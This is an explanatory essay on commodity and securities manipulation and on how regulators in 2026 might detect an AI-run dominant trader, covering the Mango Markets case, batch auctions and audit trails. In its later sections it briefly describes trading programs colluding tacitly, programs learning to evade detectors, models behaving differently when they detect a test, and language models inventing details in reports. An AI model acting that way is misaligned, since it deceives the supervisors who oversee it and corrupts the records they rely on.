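An exchange can settle contracts at the average price over a long period instead of the price at one moment. How much this helps depends on how quickly a trade's effect on the price fades.

In the earlier example of cash-settled manipulation, a trader held derivatives covering 100,000 shares and made $25,000 by selling 50,000 shares, which lowered the price by 50 cents. Suppose the settlement window was one minute long and each sale affects the price for only a minute. With a 30-minute window, the trader would do best by selling the same 50,000 shares in 30 equal pieces. Each piece would lower the price by about 1.7 cents, and the trader would make about $833 in total, a thirtieth of the profit with the one-minute window.

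A longer averaging window gives much less protection if a sale lowers the price permanently, because one large sale at the start then lowers every later price in the average. Pirrong found that gasoline prices stayed high or low long after Optiver's alleged manipulation had ended. This suggests that a longer window would have been only a partial defense, though prices might also have moved for other reasons on those days.

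Long windows also make honest traders trade throughout the window if they want to replace a futures position with the actual asset at the settlement price. The average price may also differ substantially from the price at the end of the window.

### Frequent batch auctions

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes a more radical change. An exchange would collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price in an auction, instead of matching each order as it arrives. Nobody could see the new orders until the auction was over.

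Suppose buyers want 300 shares at up to $10.03, 200 at up to $10.02 and 200 at up to $10.00. Sellers offer 200 shares at $10.00 or more, 300 at $10.02 or more and 400 at $10.04 or more. The exchange adds up how many shares people would buy and sell at each price:

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | 0 | 900 |
| $10.03 | 300 | 500 |
| $10.02 | 500 | 500 |
| $10.01 | 500 | 200 |
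| $10.00 | 700 | 200 |

The two sides match at $10.02, so 500 shares trade at that price, whichever order arrived first.

Suppose a spoofer adds an order to sell 5,000 shares at $10.03. It has no effect on this auction, because nobody has seen it and the price is still $10.02. If the spoofer offers the shares at $10.01 instead, the price falls to $10.01, but the spoofer has to sell 300 shares. A hidden order can move the price only by trading. If the exchange publishes unfilled orders after each auction, a large order at $10.03 could still mislead people before the next one. Sarao's layers of distant orders might therefore have kept some of their influence in such a market.

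Batching also reduces the advantage of speed. Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when news raises their value to $10.10. In a continuous market, the fastest firm buys them and makes $100. In a batch auction, the market maker often has time to withdraw the offer. If it doesn't, every firm that has seen the news can bid in the same auction, and their competition pushes the price toward $10.10.

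In a batch auction, a trader who alone knows the news still gets the shares for $10.00. Kyle's basic model is a batch auction, with one price for everyone, and its informed trader makes a large profit. Batching also does not stop a trader from accumulating soybeans. Its drawbacks include a short wait for everyone and difficulty linking markets, since an investor who wants to buy in one market and sell in another may have only one order filled.

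### Disclosing large positions

Ferruzzi and Porsche both benefited because others didn't know how much they held. American regulators already collect data on traders' positions but publish only summaries. In *Squeeze Play*, Pirrong explains that the CFTC's reports combine the positions of the four or eight largest traders on each side across all delivery months. They also come out after a delay. Brokers sell their customers hints about who is trading, but no broker sees the whole market.

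Publishing each large position would make it harder to build one secretly, but it would not end squeezes. In Pirrong's *Cornered* model, they happen even though every position is visible. Disclosure might make such squeezes less wasteful. In *Squeeze Play*, a large short who doesn't know the dominant trader's position offers too little to persuade that trader to settle early when the position is especially large. If the short knew the position, the two sides could agree on a price before anyone shipped soybeans up the Illinois River, though the manipulator would still get paid.

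Disclosure can also hurt traders who have done nothing wrong, because it shows predatory traders whom to attack. The press reported Tsingshan's position three weeks before the nickel squeeze. Confidential reports to the exchange avoid this danger, as long as officials act on what they learn.

### Mango Markets and its automatic rules

Anyone could use Mango Markets without giving a name. Users could deposit cryptocurrencies, trade derivatives, and borrow other users' deposits against their own holdings. The platform's software valued those holdings using an average of prices from three outside exchanges.

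The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) describes how Avraham Eisenberg used these rules on October 11, 2022. He put $5 million into each of two anonymous accounts. One bought more than 400 million contracts on Mango's own token, MNGO, from the other, at about four cents each. If the token rose, the buying account's gains would have no limit, while the selling account could lose only its $5 million deposit.

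Eisenberg then bought MNGO on all three outside exchanges. On one of them, he spent just over $75,000 in about 20 minutes, and the price rose from $0.04 to $0.45. The average price that Mango used reached $0.54. Mango's software now valued his winning position at over $200 million and let him borrow $114 million against it, almost all the funds available to lend. He withdrew the money, and MNGO fell to about $0.02.

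As with Amaranth's swaps, Eisenberg paid inflated prices in a small market to gain on a much larger position. But since he was on both sides of the contracts, his profit came from the depositors. A longer averaging window would probably have stopped him. Even if MNGO had spent a full half hour at $0.54, its 24-hour average would have risen only from four cents to about five. But after a genuine crash, a longer window would also have kept the software lending against the old, higher price for hours.

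Eisenberg said he had used the protocol "as designed", Blockworks reported. He offered to return some of the money if the exchange's token holders let him keep about $65 million as a reward for finding a flaw and agreed not to pursue a criminal investigation. He gave back $67 million in a settlement with the token holders, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025).

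A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and manipulation in April 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict in May 2025. He threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district, and he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes his reasoning that Mango had no terms of service and nothing showed that "borrow" meant a duty to repay. The software itself had measured the collateral's value, so Eisenberg had not lied about it.

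The ruling doesn't legalize everything that software permits. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged Eisenberg's trades on the outside exchanges by their effect on the wider market, not by Mango's rules. Even so, a lawyer for one of two brothers accused of tricking cryptocurrency trading bots cited the acquittal in 2026, according to DL News' *MEV bros point to Eisenberg acquittal in high-stakes hearing*.

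Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. They argue that Mango's user guide did require borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also say people could change or pause the platform, and did so after the attack. So Mango had people who could intervene, but nobody whose job was to do so within half an hour. The LME did have people with the job of intervening in March 2022, but they hesitated for a day.

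### Prevention, punishment or self-regulation

Scholars disagree about who should stop manipulation and when. Markham, who called manipulation "the unprosecutable crime" in a 1991 article, wants to prevent it with position limits, better contracts and emergency powers for exchanges. Williams, the economist who testified for the Hunts, takes a similar view. Both also want the law to ban specific acts instead of "manipulation" in general.

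The CFTC's record in court supports their pessimism. By 2017 it had won only one manipulation case at trial. In its 1982 *Indiana Farm Bureau* decision, the agency ruled that a trader who hadn't created a shortage could demand whatever price the shorts would pay. It also looked for intent at the time the trader bought the contracts. The speculator in Pirrong's *Cornered* model would pass that test, because it has no definite plan to squeeze when it buys, only a position that will let it squeeze if supplies turn out to be tight.

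Laws against fraud don't cover every corner, because a trader can corner a market without lying. When the Justice Department charged BP traders with fraud over the 2004 propane corner, a judge dismissed the case, partly for that reason. European law lists an "abusive squeeze" among its examples of manipulation. By 2017 Britain had won some commodity cases, including one against a trader who bought large amounts of Brent oil futures while drunk, but it had brought none for an abusive squeeze, despite strong evidence of a cocoa squeeze in 2010.

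Pirrong nevertheless prefers punishing a corner afterward to intervening during it. Officials who intervene during a suspected corner must guess whether the price is artificial, whereas a court can check whether the price collapsed and a glut remained after the corner ended. Officials also tend to act late, as in 1989, when Ferruzzi had already distorted prices before the exchange stepped in. He would define cornering precisely and judge a trader's intent at the time of demanding deliveries, using the same cost comparison he applied to Ferruzzi.

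This would fix much of what went wrong in the earlier cases, but it relies on courts to understand the economics, and Pirrong's examples show that they often haven't. Punishment also comes too late for victims if the manipulator can't pay. Taking away the profit doesn't compensate everyone, because the harm can be far larger than the profit, as it was with Optiver.

Easterbrook thinks exchanges will police manipulation themselves, since customers would abandon an exchange that allowed it. Pirrong replies that customers can't easily leave, because the exchange with the most trading is the cheapest place to trade, so a new exchange with better rules has trouble attracting anyone. Historical evidence supports Pirrong on this point. The Chicago Board of Trade repeatedly rejected rules against corners between 1867 and 1914, when corners were common. In the *Cornered* model, small speculators earn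 more when a large trader can squeeze the market, and such speculators and their brokers dominated exchange memberships. An exchange that intervenes moves money between its members, which is why the Hunts and Elliott both complained of unfair treatment.

### If the trader is more capable

Criminal punishment works through fear, so it is weaker when a program does the trading. The program doesn't fear prison, and its owners, who do, may not know what it has learned. Fines can still work if the owners or the program take them into account. But if regulators catch only one in twenty spoofers, the penalty for a scheme that makes $1 million has to exceed $20 million before spoofing loses money on average. Rules that require proof of intent would be especially weak, because it's possible that nobody intended to manipulate the market.

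Remedies that rely on officials' judgment work only if the trader is slow. Regulators spent six weeks asking Ferruzzi to reduce its position, while Eisenberg completed his trades in half an hour. Automatic rules are fast enough, but a capable trader can study them in advance. Porsche and Salomon's customers complied with limits that did not count all the relevant exposure, and a program could search for such omissions much more thoroughly than a lawyer. A position limit would constrain such a program only if it covered exposure across all markets and all accounts under common control.

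Designs that limit what a trade can achieve should hold up better. Even a very clever trader cannot make soybeans scarce if shorts can deliver cheaply from many places, or make a Treasury note scarce if the government sells more of it. A program that reacts in a microsecond gains little from its speed if auctions are held every tenth of a second. Averaging prices over time makes a temporary price change less valuable to anyone. These designs still let a trader profit by predicting prices better than everyone else, and there is reason to allow that if the goal is accurate prices.

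Equally capable rivals limit this kind of profit, as they do in Kyle's market. Competition also limits corners. In *Cornered*, Pirrong finds that the large speculator takes a smaller position and squeezes less when other speculators are willing to bear more risk.

But rivals protect the market only if they trade against the dominant trader. Someone who notices a corner early may make more by also buying contracts and selling them to the shorts at the inflated price. The trading programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations all learned to trade less aggressively without communicating. Once one trader controls most of the deliverable supply, rivals have little to sell, however skilled they are. And a firm whose trading system is far ahead has no equally capable rivals until others catch up.

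## What surveillance would need to detect an AI-run dominant trader

Regulators have often learned about a dominant trader from someone else. A day trader reported Sarao, dealers complained about Salomon, and SEBI started investigating Jane Street after reading about a lawsuit. If a trading program became much better than its rivals, regulators might get no such tip, because the people losing money would see only ordinary trades at slightly worse prices. Regulators would then have to find the trader in their own data.

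### What supervisors can see in late 2026

The biggest collection of trading data is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which covers American shares and the options listed on them. Brokers and exchanges report when each order arrived, where they sent it, and whether anyone changed, cancelled or filled it. The system links these reports into one history per order. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls it the only source that gives regulators order-level information across markets. CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 600 billion per trading day, ten times as many as its designers planned.

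The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) gives each customer the same code at every broker. This would help regulators link Mingran Wang's accounts at separate brokers, but not the account in his wife's name, which would normally have a different code.

Three changes in 2026 affect what regulators can learn from CAT. In January, the SEC ended the requirement to collect customers' names and other personal details, mainly to protect privacy. To find out who is behind a code, regulators now have to ask brokers, usually through an older request system called "blue sheets". Blue sheets cover completed trades but not cancelled orders, so regulators investigating a spoofer have to combine them with CAT data.

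In March, the SEC allowed CAT's operators to delete data older than three years and process new data more slowly. It expected these and other changes to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget of $248 million. Wang's trades from January 2023 were more than three years old when he pleaded guilty. Investigators can keep data they have copied, but if nobody notices a pattern within three years, the evidence of it may be lost.

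In November, the SEC proposed taking over CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, with funding from Congress instead of the industry. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would submit substantially the same data, so regulators would learn little more about a dominant trader. The proposal would also require most firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Two such clocks can differ by up to a tenth of a second, long enough for a fast program to place and cancel an order. If the program sent orders through two brokers, investigators might not be able to tell which came first.

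CAT does not cover futures. In futures markets, brokers send the CFTC daily reports on every customer whose position exceeds a certain size, and the CFTC can require large traders to disclose who owns and controls their accounts. The CFTC spotted Ferruzzi through reports like these. A similar report for listed options gives customers' positions at the start and end of each day. Daily reports work well for detecting a corner, which takes weeks to build, but they could miss a position that a trader builds and closes within a day, as Jane Street largely did on January 17, 2024.

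European investment firms report their trades to national regulators by the end of the next working day. Each report includes a code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and another for the one that carried it out. Each firm chooses its own codes, so two firms that run the same model will report different ones. The codes also cover only decisions made inside the reporting firm. If a hedge fund's AI system sends orders through a bank, the bank's report identifies the fund as the client but not the fund's algorithm.

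Private derivatives go into another set of databases, which American and European regulators created after the 2008 financial crisis. The records exist, but they use different formats and belong to different authorities. In 2022, one large nickel trader spread its position across twelve brokers and banks. To add up such a position, a supervisor has to match the trader's private contracts with its futures, often across national borders, without counting the banks' own hedges as separate bets.

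### What the earlier cases require

A supervisor looking for a dominant trader would need five kinds of information:

| Information | Case that shows why | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls each account | Wang traded in his wife's name | Partial, and better for large traders |
| Which model makes the decisions | Simulated programs traded almost like one trader | European codes for algorithms inside reporting firms |
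| The trader's total position | Most of Tsingshan's position was reportedly in private contracts | Scattered across databases |
| Prices in related markets | Soybeans became too expensive in Chicago | Mostly public |
| How much profit came from moving prices | Jane Street may have made most of its January 17 profit by prediction | Supervisors have to estimate it |

American rules already cover trading spread across several accounts. Anyone who controls the trading of $20 million of shares in a day, directly or through others, has to register with the SEC as a large trader and give brokers an identification number. This works when one person or company makes the trading decisions, but AI agents can make it unclear who makes them.

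The American broker Robinhood has launched a service that lets customers' AI agents trade in their accounts, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). Suppose 100,000 customers of such a service use the same model, and it buys $2,000 of one stock for each of them on the same day. Together the purchases total $200 million, ten times the registration threshold, but the audit trail shows 100,000 small investors. It's unclear whether the model's supplier would count as controlling those trades, especially if each customer gave the agent its own instructions.

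*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, proposes that every agent able to place or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company responsible for it. If an agent creates other agents, they would inherit its regulatory status. This would prevent a trader from disowning its programs, but in the example it would produce 100,000 sponsors. Supervisors would also need to know which model each agent uses.

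Supervisors need to know more than a model's name, because a program that keeps learning may trade differently next month. The AFM wants firms to record each version of a model, when they retrained it, how they changed its objective and when people intervened. A supervisor could then check whether a suspicious trading pattern began after a particular change.

If firms also kept working copies of old versions, supervisors could run a test that is impossible with human traders. They could put the program in a simulated market where displayed orders do not affect other traders, let it learn from the results, and see whether it stops placing large orders that it later cancels. If it had been using those orders to move prices, it would no longer gain from them. But the test's reliability would depend on how accurate the simulation is, and some models may behave differently when they detect a test.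 The simple programs in Goldstein's experiments could not detect one, but the AFM cites research suggesting that language models sometimes comply with rules because they detect that they are being evaluated.

Seeing only part of a trader's position can be worse than seeing none of it. In the earlier example of cash-settled manipulation, a trader lost $25,000 selling 50,000 shares but gained $50,000 on derivatives. A stock exchange that saw only the share sales would see only the loss, and might conclude that the trader was a victim.

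Relative prices exposed the soybean corner, and a supervisor can check them without knowing who is trading. They are less useful for detecting small distortions. Coscia's false orders moved copper by a few hundredths of a percent, well within normal variation. A trader active in all the related markets could also move their prices together, leaving no unusual gap between them.

None of these records cover the information that programs read. In April 2025, a false post on X from an account with about 1,100 followers claimed that President Trump was considering a pause in tariffs. The S&P 500 went from a loss of 4.7 percent to a gain of 3.4 percent within minutes, before the White House denied the story. The AFM attributes the swing partly to trading models that reacted to the rumor, though many people also read it. If someone spread such a rumor to profit from it, their trading record could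 look like a lucky bet.

### Separating prediction from price impact

Even with complete records, a supervisor would have to work out why a trader made money. Suppose a trader holds derivatives that cover 100,000 shares and gain value when the share price falls. The price starts at $50.00, the trader sells 50,000 shares while the derivatives are settling, and the settlement price is $48.80. The next day the price rises to $49.30 without any news, so the supervisor estimates that the sales lowered the price by 50 cents and that it would have fallen by the other 70 cents anyway.

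| | From the fall of 70 cents | From the trader's own sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | $70,000 | $50,000 | $120,000 |
| Shares sold too cheaply | $0 | −$25,000 | −$25,000 |
| Profit | $70,000 | $25,000 | $95,000 |

About a quarter of the profit came from moving the price. Under SEBI's method in the Jane Street case, which counts all the options profit without subtracting losses on shares, the unlawful gain would be $120,000.

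The weak point is the estimate of 50 cents. If the share price typically moves by $1 a day for other reasons, one day of data is almost no help in estimating the effect of the sales. Averaging over 16 similar days would reduce the typical error to 25 cents, and an effect of 50 cents would just reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

More data does not solve the problem if the trader is also good at predicting prices. A skilled forecaster sells before prices fall, so prices will tend to fall after its sales even if the sales have no effect. The supervisor would then mistake good forecasts for price impact, and this error would grow with the trader's forecasting skill.

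A price that bounces back after the trader stops is better evidence that the trader moved it, since a move the trader had only predicted would not be expected to reverse. But some price impact lasts, and gasoline prices did not bounce back quickly after Optiver's alleged manipulation. Supervisors could also ask for the firm's own forecasts of its price impact. Large traders usually make these to decide how to split their orders, and a forecast made before the trade is harder to dismiss than a regulator's calculation afterward. But a program that learned by trial and reward may not contain such a forecast.

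### The false-alarm problem

When manipulation is rare, even a detector that is 99 percent accurate can produce alerts that are nearly all false. Suppose supervisors check a million account-days (one account's trading on one day), of which 100 are manipulative. A detector that catches 99 percent of manipulation and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest trading would produce 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. If each alert takes an hour to check, the roughly 10,100 alerts would take one analyst about five years.

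| Manipulation caught | Honest trading wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Reducing false alerts therefore helps much more than catching the last few manipulators. Supervisors could wait until the detector has flagged the same account several times, much as prosecutors of spoofers look for thousands of repetitions, but this would remove fewer false alerts than it would if the detector's mistakes were independent. A market maker whose honest trading looks suspicious on Monday will probably look suspicious on Tuesday too.

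Looking for a dominant trader is easier than looking for manipulation in general, because supervisors can start with the largest positions. Suppose the 1,000 largest account-days include 10 of the 100 manipulative ones. The first detector would produce about 20 alerts, half of them correct. But a trader who splits a position among many accounts drops out of this smaller group unless supervisors can connect the accounts. Linking accounts and positions may therefore reduce false alarms more than a better detector would.

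Adaptive traders may also learn to avoid triggering fixed rules. If alerts lead to lost profits, training a program on profit can steer it away from the behavior that triggers them, even if nobody intended it to evade detection. A detector's accuracy on past cases may therefore overstate its future accuracy. Large positions and distorted prices are harder to avoid, because a trader's profit often depends on them.

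Regulators are starting to use AI too. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reported in December that agencies were using it to monitor exposures and communication. Better software could examine far more alerts than human analysts can, but it would work with the same incomplete records. Those records could also get worse. The AFM warns that when firms use language models to help write regulatory reports, the models may fill gaps in the data with plausible but false details.

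### Manipulation without intent

Once supervisors find harmful trading, they still have to show that it was unlawful. American manipulation law depends mainly on the trader's state of mind. *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), a series by a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, describes the doctrine as built around "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". In Coscia's case, the programmer explained what Coscia had asked for. A program that learns to spoof by trial and error, which in the AFM's words "merely learns that it works", needs no such request.

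The law on collusion has a similar gap. Goldstein explains that regulators have required evidence of communication or intent because they believed people would struggle to sustain collusion without communicating. If programs can learn to hold back without communicating, the lack of such evidence no longer suggests that they are competing.

American regulators can also punish some reckless conduct in civil cases. A firm might be reckless if it kept running its program after receiving a warning that the program appeared to be spoofing. Warnings could therefore establish what a firm knew, as the Indian exchange's letter to Jane Street did in February 2025. But the firm would keep the profits it made before the warning, and it would have a reason not to examine its program too closely until one arrived.

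European law relies more on effects. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids orders and other behavior likely to give misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, whether or not anyone intended this. According to the AFM, the regulation's phrase "any other behaviour" might even cover feeding false data to other firms' models. A trader can defend itself by showing it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Criminal penalties generally still require intent.

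A test based only on a trade's effects would catch too many people. The mutual fund company whose hedge helped set off the 2010 flash crash moved the market far more than Coscia did. A legitimate-reasons defense protects such sellers, but it brings back the question of purpose. Courts could instead ask whether a program's trades would have made sense if they had not moved prices, the test Pirrong applied to Ferruzzi. They could do this without having to establish intent, but they would need a reliable estimate of price impact, which is hardest to get for a trader who also predicts well.

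Another answer is to hold the firm that deploys a program liable for what it does. Davis Polk expects the key question of the next decade to be which system caused an outcome and who put it into the market. The AFM takes the view that firms are already fully accountable for their systems in Europe, where the rules require them to test trading algorithms and make sure they do not behave in unintended ways. In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that watches for risks to the financial system, warned that heads of trading would be responsible if AI trading went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*

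Automatic liability would remove a firm's incentive to stay ignorant of what its program does. It would also punish firms that had tested their programs carefully and could not have foreseen the harm. Large firms can absorb that risk more easily than small ones, so the rule could leave markets with fewer capable competitors, which are one of the main protections against a dominant trader. Liability deters less when the damage exceeds what the firm can pay.

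It can also be hard to decide which firm deployed the program. One company may train the model, another may supply its data, a broker may connect it to the exchange, and a customer may tell it what to do. Making the sponsor liable formally settles who is responsible, but the sponsor may be a customer with $2,000 at stake and little ability to test the model or pay for the harm it causes. Making the model's supplier liable would hold someone with more control responsible, though the supplier may not know how customers are using the model.

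### What regulators did in 2026

The AFM's proposals come closest to meeting the requirements above, though so far they are topics for debate rather than new rules. They would show who is responsible for an agent and how its model has changed, but not the trader's total position. The AFM also suggests that regulators look more closely at firms with opaque or unstable models than at firms with well-governed ones. This makes sense for preventing accidents, but a well-governed firm can still become dominant by buying most of the deliverable supply.

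The AFM sees a danger in concentration. AI trading takes a lot of computing power and data, so a few firms may come to handle most of the volume. They could then recognize one another even on an anonymous exchange and adjust their trading to whoever is on the other side. The AFM adds that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not yet widespread, which gives regulators some time to decide what data they need.

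In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, published a study of AI adoption in securities markets. Such surveys can help regulators decide where to look. But regulators cannot detect a dominant trader from adoption figures, because a firm with an exceptional system counts as one adopter, the same as a firm that uses AI to summarize company reports.

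LexBlog reported in July that two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, were both developing rules for the use of AI. The CFTC already has position reports that name traders, and a search for a dominant trader would start with these. AI tools could search the reports for accounts that build related positions at the same time, and compare those positions with prices in other markets. Without data on private contracts and shares, the tools would still miss a trader that divides its position among those markets. AI tools that read traders' messages might have exposed spoofing at JPMorgan's metals desk years earlier, but a learning program may not send any messages.

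British officials have given the most public warnings. In November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Jonathan Hall's warning that agents might collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Later that month, the committee he sits on examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026). In April, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that the Bank's planned tests also focus on herding.

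A test for herding measures how similarly firms trade, so it could expose a shared model that makes many small traders act like a large one. It could miss a single firm that outperforms everyone else, because that firm need not trade like the others. In calm markets, such a firm may appear only as a reliable buyer and seller with unusually high profits. The Bank could study this by adding one agent with much more capital or a better model than the others to its simulated market, then checking whether supervisors could detect it from their usual data.

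In October, Nikhil Rathi, who heads Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), raised a concern closer to the problem of a single dominant firm. Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026) reports his view that AI has magnified the risks of concentration and market abuse as well as volatility. To act on that concern, regulators would have to measure how much of each market one firm or one model controls. The FCA's new commodity rules, which make exchanges consider private positions, are a step toward this for some contracts, but they don't require anyone to identify the model behind a position.
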